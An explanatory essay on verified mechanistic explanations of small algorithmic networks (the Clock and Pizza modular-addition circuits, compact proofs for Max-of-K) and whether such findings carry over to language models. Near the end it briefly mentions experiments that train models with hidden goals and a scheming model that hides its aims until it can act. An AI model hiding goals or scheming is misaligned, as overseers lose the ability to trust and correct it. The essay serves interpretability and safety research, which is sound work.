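# Whether verified explanations of small algorithmic networks tell us anything about language models

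## What are these small networks, and what was found inside them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network produces its output step by step. An account of those steps is called a mechanistic explanation. The most complete ones are of toy models, small networks that researchers train on one fully specified task, such as adding two numbers on a clock face, so that they can study the workings in full. For a few of these networks, researchers have used the explanation to prove something about the network's accuracy. Nobody has such a complete explanation of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the interest in toy models therefore depends on the transfer argument, the claim that what people learn from them also holds, in some form,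 for language models.

### Networks, transformers and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies a list of input numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, and then repeats this with the new list. One sum together with its non-linear step is called a neuron. In the networks discussed here, the non-linear step is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The intermediate numbers computed for a given input are the network's activations.

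A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands or millions of times.

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or any other symbols. It has four kinds of part that matter below:

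- The embedding is a lookup table that gives each token its own list of numbers, or vector.
- Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. Each attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can read, and the tokens themselves determine how much each position counts.
- The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a layer of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time.
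- The unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. The output with the highest logit is the network's answer.

A language model is a transformer, usually with many layers and billions of weights, trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token.

A network's developers chose the architecture and wrote the training program, and they can print out every weight. But they have no explanation of what the weights do together, because the training program found them and attached no labels. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its Claude models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and that it does not understand how they do most of what they do. When researchers find something recognisable inside a network, they usually describe it as a feature or a circuit. A feature is a property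 of the input that the network represents in its activations, and a circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation.

### Clock arithmetic and groups

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces modular addition with the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Adding two numbers modulo 12 means adding them in the usual way and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Any other modulus works the same way. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 makes 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

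Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must do nothing, and every element must have one that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 6 under addition modulo 7 form a group, in which 0 does nothing and 3 undoes 4.

The six rearrangements, or permutations, of three objects form another group. Swapping the first two places of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. So the order of composition matters here, unlike in addition.

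Two more ideas from group theory come up repeatedly in work on these networks. The first is the coset, which is built from a subgroup, a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, "do nothing" and "swap the first two places" form a subgroup of the six permutations of ABC, because combining them always gives one of the same two. If each is followed by a swap of the last two places, ABC becomes ACB and BCA. The two resulting permutations form a coset, and both put C in the middle. The original pair leaves C at the end, and a third pair puts it at the front, so the cosets sort all six permutations by where C lands. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) give the same kind of example for four objects and report that networks trained on larger permutation groups learn this structure.

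A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 7, one representation assigns to each number n the matrix that rotates the plane by n sevenths of a full turn. Rotating by five sevenths and then by four sevenths is the same as rotating by two sevenths, which matches 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into smaller independent blocks, because no line through the origin stays in place under all the rotations.

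The obvious matrices for the permutations of three objects shuffle the three coordinates of a vector, and they can be split into smaller blocks. Every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction forms a one-dimensional block, and a two-dimensional block remains. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses irreducible representations, which cannot be split this way, to describe networks trained on many different groups. It treats modular addition as the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

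In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced these tasks as a test bed for training. They wrote out the full table of an operation such as addition, division or the composition of permutations, left some cells blank, and trained a network to fill them in. The network received each element as a bare symbol, without decimal digits or any other notation that would reveal its structure. A network learning addition modulo 113 this way starts with 113 unrelated labels, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

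Power, Burda and colleagues also found that a network would fit the cells in its training set perfectly while doing no better than chance on the blanks. Much later in training, its accuracy on the blanks would climb towards 100%. They called this grokking and used the word in their paper's title.

### A network that adds modulo 113

The best-known explanation of such a network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo the prime 113. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it gives its answer at the equals sign. The network has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It has about 227,000 weights in total, far fewer than language models have.

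There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Training used 30% of them and made 40,000 passes over that set. It also applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight unless the weight helps to lower the loss. The network fitted the training sums early on, but its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100% only after roughly 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then reverse engineered the result and found a three-step algorithm that treats the numbers as positions on a circle, much as a clock does. Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

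The network represents a number n by the cosine and sine of the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once around the circle in order. With k = 14, they go around 14 times, so neighbouring numbers lie far apart. The pair cos(wn) and sin(wn) is called a Fourier feature. The embedding table holds these values for a and b.

**Add the angles.** The network needs the cosine and sine of w(a + b), but it has only the separate values for a and b. Two identities from school trigonometry bridge the gap:

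cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Wrapping around at 113 needs no separate treatment, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to where it started.

In the last step, the network scores each possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, which happens exactly when c is the right answer. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, they can be stored in the output weights, so this step takes only multiplication by constants and addition.

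The second step is the difficult one for a neural network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer only adds. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the vectors it reads by attention weights that also depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention to the input a varies as a wave of a single frequency. Two of the four heads use this to form the products. The other two appear only to amplify the embedding, and the neurons in the MLP help complete the identities.

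### Working 5 + 4 modulo 7

For example, with a smaller modulus of 7 and frequency 1, each unit adds a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2, which is 5 + 4 modulo 7.

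The score for c = 2 is then 1. The scores for its neighbours 1 and 3 are 0.62, which is closer than one would like. Adding a second set of scores, computed in the same way with frequency 2, separates them:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
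| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Every frequency gives the right answer its top score, but different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so the errors partly cancel when the scores are added. This increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 would have produced a lead of only 0.75, with scores of 2 for the right answer and 1.25 for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

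With 113 numbers on the circle, the problem is much worse, because some wrong answer scores 0.998 whichever single frequency the network uses. At frequency 14, the candidates 8 away from the right answer score 0.998, but at frequency 35 they score −0.99. Candidates 16 away score high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but frequency 52 lowers their total with a score of −0.65.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain why weight decay favours combining several frequencies over making the weights larger. Either can lower the loss by a similar amount, but larger weights incur a greater penalty. Their network, which added modulo 67 with only 24 neurons and 3,216 weights, settled on frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

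### The evidence for the explanation

People can easily see a pattern that isn't there in a quarter of a million numbers, so the case for the Clock depends on how Nanda and colleagues checked it. They first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding table. This calculation breaks a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies for this modulus had any noticeable strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

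The map from the MLP neurons to the logits was similarly simple. Ten of a possible 113 independent directions in the activations accounted for nearly all of it, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each of those directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the full set of about 1.4 million logits for all the sums.

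Such matching patterns could still be a by-product of some other mechanism. Ablations, in which researchers delete or replace part of a network's computation and measure the effect on its performance, provide stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give. When they kept the ten directions and removed everything else, the loss fell to half its original value. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly harmed performance, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

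These results make it unlikely that the network relies on another method for more than a small part of its performance. The improvement after deletion suggests that most of what the explanation leaves out is noise, probably left over from training.

The explanation fits single neurons less closely. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behaved largely as it predicts: a simple formula in one frequency captured over 85% of each neuron's variation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 fell below the 85% threshold, and Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged in this test. The explanation is therefore very good but approximate, and using it to prove something about the network's accuracy takes further work.

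The researchers also used the explanation to track the five frequencies through training. They found that the network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The Clock mechanism then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. During those roughly 8,000 passes, someone who looked only at test results would have thought the network had just memorised its training sums. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which let accuracy on unseen sums jump.

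Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points and found the same algorithm each time, though each run used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between runs. The algorithm also appeared with two layers, with other primes and with more training data. The fit was sometimes looser, and in the network trained on 80% of the sums, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Zhong and colleagues later showed that a modest change in architecture can produce a different circular algorithm, called the Pizza.

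More recent work has kept the core of this account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports two-layer networks in which each of 512 neurons carries a single frequency, although together the neurons cover all 11 available frequencies rather than just a few. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the sum of cosines as the established mechanism and rechecks it on new networks that add modulo 31. These networks also depend on a small set of frequencies.

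### One task and a finite table

Much of this success comes from the task. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, each with one easily computed correct answer. Nanda and colleagues could run the network on all of them, so they left no input untested. They could also draw on centuries of mathematics to work out what a solution might look like. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) likewise distinguishes algorithmic datasets, which contain every possible combination of input and output, from ordinary training data, which are a sample from an often unknown distribution.

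A language model uses the same weights to translate, write code, recall facts and do arithmetic, and nobody could write out a full table of its inputs and correct outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. Many requests also have no single right answer to compare the output with.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual effort for a network that solves one simple task with one circuit. They expected larger models to use more and larger circuits on much harder tasks. Anthropic's experience two years later was consistent with this. Its method for tracing circuits in Claude captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short, simple prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

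## What does it mean to verify an explanation of a network?

A verified explanation is a mechanistic explanation that has passed a stated test, so its value depends on the test. The usual tests, from weakest to strongest, are a plausible reading of the weights, causal intervention, exhaustive testing and formal proof. Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the Clock ranged from waves in the embedding table to ablations, and some of it was much stronger than the rest.

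### What each kind of test rules out

Reading the weights and activations is enough to rule out explanations that contradict them. For instance, the Clock would have been ruled out if the embedding table had shown no waves. But a pattern can be present without the network using it in the proposed way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, raise this objection to an earlier formula for modular addition, whose author had shown only that the weights roughly followed single waves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to several studies in which plausible explanations of networks turned out to be misleading.

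A causal intervention, such as an ablation, rules out patterns that accompany the right answer without contributing to it. It can still miss mistakes in an explanation's intermediate steps, because researchers usually compare only the outputs.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) compared the intermediate steps of an explanation with those of the network, as well as the outputs. They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be made true by some choice of true and false for each variable, then tested two explanations of its hidden neurons. The simpler explanation looked better on outputs alone, disagreeing with the network's final answer in at most 0.3% of cases, against 1.3% for the more detailed one. But it described the inside of the network less accurately, getting the pattern of active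 neurons wrong in up to 31% of cases, against 18%.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested whether errors build up when each step of an explanation takes its input from the explanation's previous step instead of from the network. Nanda and colleagues had not tested the Clock this way. The Clock passed with no mismatches in the sample when intermediate values were counted as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When Palumbo and colleagues compared the values themselves, rounded to one decimal place, the middle step failed completely. The Clock therefore predicts the network's answers far better than it predicts the exact intermediate values.

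Testing an explanation on a sample of inputs also doesn't show whether it holds for the rest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan found in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that circuits that match an image-recognition network on sampled inputs can stop matching it after very small changes to those inputs. They used solver programs to find circuits that keep matching under such changes.

When the inputs form a finite table, such as the 12,769 sums, testing every one removes any doubt about whether the network gets any of them wrong. However, a person can do this without having an explanation of how the network works. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP of their Pizza networks on every input and confirmed that it doubled an angle, but as Yip and colleagues point out, this does not explain how the neurons do it.

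A formal proof covers every input in its scope without necessarily running the network on each one. Testing the network on every input also proves its accuracy, and gives the exact figure, but that proof is extremely long. An explanation is useful if it makes a much shorter proof possible.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed bound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how to use explanations in this way. A compact proof is a proof of a lower bound on a network's accuracy that costs less to check than running every input. The method has four steps:

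1. Choose the inputs and state how often each one occurs. The aim is to bound the network's average accuracy over them.
2. Use the explanation to write a verifier program, C, which takes the network's weights and returns a number.
3. Prove mathematically that, for every possible setting of the weights, the number C returns is no higher than the network's true accuracy.
4. Run C on the weights of the trained network. The result is the guaranteed bound, b.

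In step 2, the programmer uses the explanation to see which calculations C can simplify. For everything that the explanation leaves out, C uses the values that would lower the accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher might instead replace the unexplained part with zeros or averages and hope that these are representative.

Because the theorem in step 3 holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee. It just leads to a low one. (The theorem does assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Gross and colleagues left that gap for later work.)

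The quality of a proof depends on its tightness, which is the lower bound b divided by the true accuracy, and on the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C, the program that computes b. A program that always returns zero needs no arithmetic but is useless, while running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. The interesting proofs give a bound above zero with fewer operations than running every input.

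### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They mostly used K = 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Four numbers was the longest sequence for which running every input was still practical. Each network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head, 32-dimensional vectors and no MLP, for a total of only 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

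The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If a sequence contains 41, 40 and two much smaller numbers, 41 gets roughly 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the sequence hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the attention head.

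Gross and colleagues derived 102 verifier programs from this explanation. One runs the network on every input. Another, the cubic program, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so the researchers could prove that if a network handles all the relevant simplified sequences correctly, it also handles the original sequence correctly. The number of combinations to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is.

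The other 100 programs are faster still because they find worst cases for different parts of the network separately, which avoids looping over three numbers at once. The result can be far too pessimistic. If two quantities both depend on the last number in the sequence, for example, a program may combine the first quantity's value when that number is 5 with the second's value when it is 60, although the last number cannot be both. If the researcher knows that one quantity varies mainly with the last number, the program can add that quantity's average for each last number to the other quantity and take the worst case only for the small remainder.

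| Verifier program | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Faster than cubic, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Faster than cubic, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Faster than cubic, cheapest bound on attention errors | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic program's bound is less than five percentage points below the accuracy found by running every input, and computing it takes about four million times fewer operations. The averaging trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation, and it relies on something the researchers knew about the network.

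Gross and colleagues studied the link between understanding and proof length more generally by counting how many free parameters each proof leaves to brute calculation. They call this number the proof's unexplained dimensionality. It falls from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the cubic one and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the faster ones. Shorter proofs therefore tended to contain more understanding, though the researchers call this correlation only suggestive. They designed all the proofs themselves and based them on one explanation of one kind of network.

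Comparing networks under the same type of proof gives some further evidence. The explanation treats attention scores as varying along a single direction, from small numbers to large ones. Networks that fit this description more closely received tighter bounds, and in the clearest case the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The researchers also could not explain how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 dimensions, so they could not shorten that part of the proof and had to multiply out the matrices in full.

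### Errors that grow on paper

The drop to 31.6% in the last row of the table comes from what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The explanation accounts for the main directions in each matrix, and the rest looks like random noise.

In the network examined most closely, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. This is harmless, since the score rises by about 7 on the same scale from each number to the next. But finding that figure requires multiplying out the matrices, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid. If the program instead treats each remainder separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst way, the estimate grows to about 43. With a measure of each matrix's size that takes less computation, it grows to 2,732.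 The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error that large would make the guarantee worthless.

Gross and colleagues found better ways to bound the error. One gave a bound of 5.67 but still required multiplying some of the matrices. Another gave a looser bound of 97, but the number of operations it needed was only proportional to the number of weights. Using the second kind of bound instead of the first cut this network's guaranteed accuracy from about 64% to 29%.

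The remainders do not line up in the worst way, but nobody has a short argument for why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such argument exists. If they are right, the problem should get worse in deeper networks, and these networks have only one layer. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, takes a similar view. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal", and ARC instead works on mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from the weights.

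### An MLP that adds up rectangles

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP, which makes them easier to analyse than most transformers. Yip and colleagues analysed the MLP in networks that add a and b modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Attention in these networks is fixed, so the heads average the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2 (or directly opposite it), and the MLP has to double this angle.

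Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own offset angle, φ. Apart from a scaling factor, its activation is roughly ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], and its output weight for a candidate answer c is roughly cos(wc + 2φ). The offset in the output is almost exactly twice the offset in the input, and the neurons' offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

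∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the Clock's score for the answer c, multiplied by a constant. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The neuron's offset determines where the program measures the curve's height, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

This gives an error bound that takes little compute to calculate. After Yip and colleagues separate out the linear part of the ReLU, the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. This limits the error from each rectangle to an amount that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. A program can add up these limits in one pass through the neurons, and the sum bounds the total error for every a, b and c.

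The guaranteed limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral for the network's four frequencies. The researchers also ran every input and found that the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A limit below 100% is evidence that the explanation is at least partly correct. But the limit applies to only one part of the MLP, and an error of 50% would be too large to guarantee that the right answer gets the highest score.

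The limits are loose for much the same reason as in Max-of-K. Where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no way to account for this without much more computation. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different seeds. In 100 of these, every neuron had the matching input and output frequencies that the explanation requires. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. For these frequencies, the median guaranteed limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

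The work also found that most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which the original Pizza account had missed. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the Pizza signal vanishes. The second wave favours the right answer in just those cases. As a result, the Clock's formula explains 98% of the variance in the network's logits, while the Pizza's formula explains only 86%.

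### Beating brute force

A compact proof saves no time for the modulus-113 network, because a computer can run all 12,769 sums almost instantly. But running a language model on all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts would take about 3 × 10²¹ years, even at a billion billion prompts per second. Any guarantee that covers all those prompts would need a proof that takes far less computation than running the model on each one.

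The most encouraging result on this point comes from longer versions of Max-of-K. Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. They reused the cubic program to prove, in under two minutes, that the networks' average accuracies were at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic program needed about 2²⁹ operations, sixteen times as many as for four numbers.

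A cubic program would still be feasible at the scale of a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because the cube of 50,000 is about 10¹⁴, close to the number of operations in the brute-force proof for four numbers. But the program relies on a theorem about one-layer transformers without an MLP, on tasks where the answer is one of the inputs. A proof about a language model would need a comparable theorem for many layers and much messier tasks, which nobody has proved.

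### Guarantees cover only the stated inputs

Step 1 of the method, choosing the inputs, is easy for Max-of-K. Gross and colleagues gave every possible sequence the same weight, so the guarantee covers every valid input. They note that other weightings would also work, since the proof bounds accuracy separately for different groups of inputs. For a language model, someone would first have to define mathematically which prompts count, how often each occurs and which answers are correct.

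The choice matters because an explanation can fit a network very well on familiar inputs and fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to predict which bracket would close. The researchers then simplified the network using methods common in interpretability work. In one case, they reduced the vectors that determine attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four.

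On sequences with familiar structures, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so a researcher who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which put all the attention on a single position, would have led them to overestimate it. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right.

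Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that they trained on Java code and then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. None of these simplifications came with a proof, so the study is not evidence against compact proofs themselves. But it shows why a good fit on the training distribution is a poor basis for predicting what a network will do in new situations, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

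### Accuracy is not the whole story

Even within its stated inputs, a guarantee of at least 95% average accuracy does not identify the other 5% of inputs, or show whether they are the network's mistakes or gaps in the proof. For Max-of-K they are nearly all gaps, which is known only because the researchers could also run the network on every input. A high average is also compatible with rare but very harmful failures.

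A proof also does not show that its explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and these averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also used causal interventions to test two different algorithms for XOR, and both received perfect scores.

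The number of valid explanations rose steeply in larger networks and fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such small networks may not be representative. Their tests also allowed an explanation to pass while ignoring part of the network. An explanation like the Clock, which has to reproduce over a million logits, probably has fewer serious alternatives.

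Still, rival explanations do occur in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who gave mutually inconsistent explanations of networks trained on the same group-composition task. Compact proofs are one way to compare such explanations, since the better one should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of group composition has since produced such a bound.

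The existence of other explanations may not matter to someone who only wants a guarantee, because the bound is valid either way. It matters more for the transfer argument, because if two different algorithms describe a small network equally well, it is unclear which one researchers should expect to find in a language model.

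## Why might findings in small networks carry over to language models?

The argument that findings in small networks carry over to language models has at least four versions, and people who disagree about it are often discussing different ones. Language models might contain the same mechanisms as small networks, or share only some general principles with them. Small networks might instead be useful for testing research methods. They might also serve as a warning, because researchers who can't explain a few hundred weights are unlikely to explain billions. Each version has its own premise, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

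### The same mechanism

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what time it will be three hours after ten o'clock. According to the most direct version of the transfer argument, the language model computes the answer with the Clock algorithm or something close to it. If so, a researcher who understood the modulus-113 network would already have most of the explanation, and would only need to find where the mechanism is in the language model.

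This version depends on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. It needs a strong form of the hypothesis, because the same mechanism would have to appear despite changes in both scale and task. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in each of their repeated runs, but those networks shared a design and a task. A language model has many thousands of times more weights, and it is trained to predict text rather than to complete a table of sums, so it learns whatever arithmetic helps with that prediction.

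In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay about the field's long-term hopes, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah (2023) describes what depends on universality. If it holds in the strongest sense, he writes, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table, and use the catalogue on every later model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah expects universality to be true to at least some extent, mainly because many features recur across image-recognition networks.

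Olah also thinks the study of circuits could survive without universality, since people could still study the models they care about most. The case for studying toy models depends more on universality. A network that adds modulo 113 is of little interest in itself, so if its mechanism appears nowhere else, explaining it has to be useful in some other way.

### The same principles

A weaker version is that language models follow the same general rules as small networks without reusing their algorithms. For example, networks might tend to represent anything that repeats in a cycle, such as hours, weekdays or months, as positions on a circle, regardless of how they then use it. A researcher who knew this would know what to look for, but not how the rest of the computation works.

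Expecting a finding to carry over assumes that whatever produced the pattern in the small network is also at work in the large one. If circles come from the structure of wrap-around quantities, they should appear wherever such quantities matter, but they may not if they come from the way researchers trained the small network. For instance, Pearce and colleagues' explanation of why a network combines several frequencies relies on weight decay penalizing large weights, so it gives much less reason to expect several frequencies in a model trained with little or no weight decay.

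Much of Olah's optimism about understanding large models rests on general patterns in how networks organise their features. Features in image-recognition networks often form families whose members differ only in a variable such as orientation, scale or hue, and the weights connecting them vary in the same orderly way. Some language models have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, and these seem to form a family with two variables, token and language. A model with millions of features might then be understandable in the same way as a large database, because its features are organised.

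Principles are easier to confirm than mechanisms, which is partly a weakness. For example, if a language model represented hours as a circle but didn't use that circle to produce its answers, it would still fit the principle "networks represent hours as circles". But we would learn almost nothing from the circle about how the model works out the time.

### Methods tested against a known answer

Researchers can also use a toy model to test their tools. They know how the modulus-113 network works, so they can run a new circuit-finding program on it and see whether the program recovers the Clock. If it does, they have some reason to trust the program on a language model, where nobody knows the right answer, even if the language model contains nothing like the Clock.

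What matters is whether the test bench includes the things that make language models hard to explain. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists several of these:

- Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, at the price of interference between them. It is especially awkward when a feature is spread over several layers.
- Self-repair happens when other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have deleted, so that an ablation makes the deleted part look less important than it was.
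- Current models also write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and read the results, which makes the whole computation much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

A one-layer network that outputs a single number cannot spread features over several layers or use tools, so a method can pass every test on such a network without showing that it can handle either. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses the Clock algorithm in a network where everyone agrees it exists probably shouldn't be trusted anywhere.

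Researchers can deliberately build difficulties into the test. Google DeepMind's team favors experiments in which one group trains a language model to have a hidden goal and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to uncover it. These experiments are very different from studying modular addition, but they also test methods on a case where somebody knows the answer. The team and toy-model researchers disagree about how realistic that case has to be.

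### Failure carries over better than success

The remaining version of the argument is pessimistic. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center reports that it has not managed to fully explain a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. It calls understanding such networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models.

The premise is that explaining a language model is at least as hard as explaining the small network. ARC's reason is that language models can easily do the small networks' tasks. This isn't quite conclusive, because a large model might do the same task in a tidier way, since it doesn't have to fit its computation into 16 neurons. But a full explanation of the language model would also have to cover everything else it does, so it is hard to see how it could be easier overall.

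If people must be able to explain hundreds of weights before they can explain billions, then failing with hundreds means they aren't ready for billions, but succeeding only removes one reason to think the larger task is impossible. For example, Gross and colleagues' theorem about Max-of-K covers only one-layer networks.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who aren't seeking a full explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether a model is lying in a particular conversation could make progress without explaining ARC's network.

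### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives two main reasons for wanting a full explanation of how a model works. First, two very different accounts of a model can predict the same outward behaviour. A model that behaves well because it is trustworthy may look just like one that is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims until it can act on them. Second, Gao compares studying behaviour alone to fixing a program by adding print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

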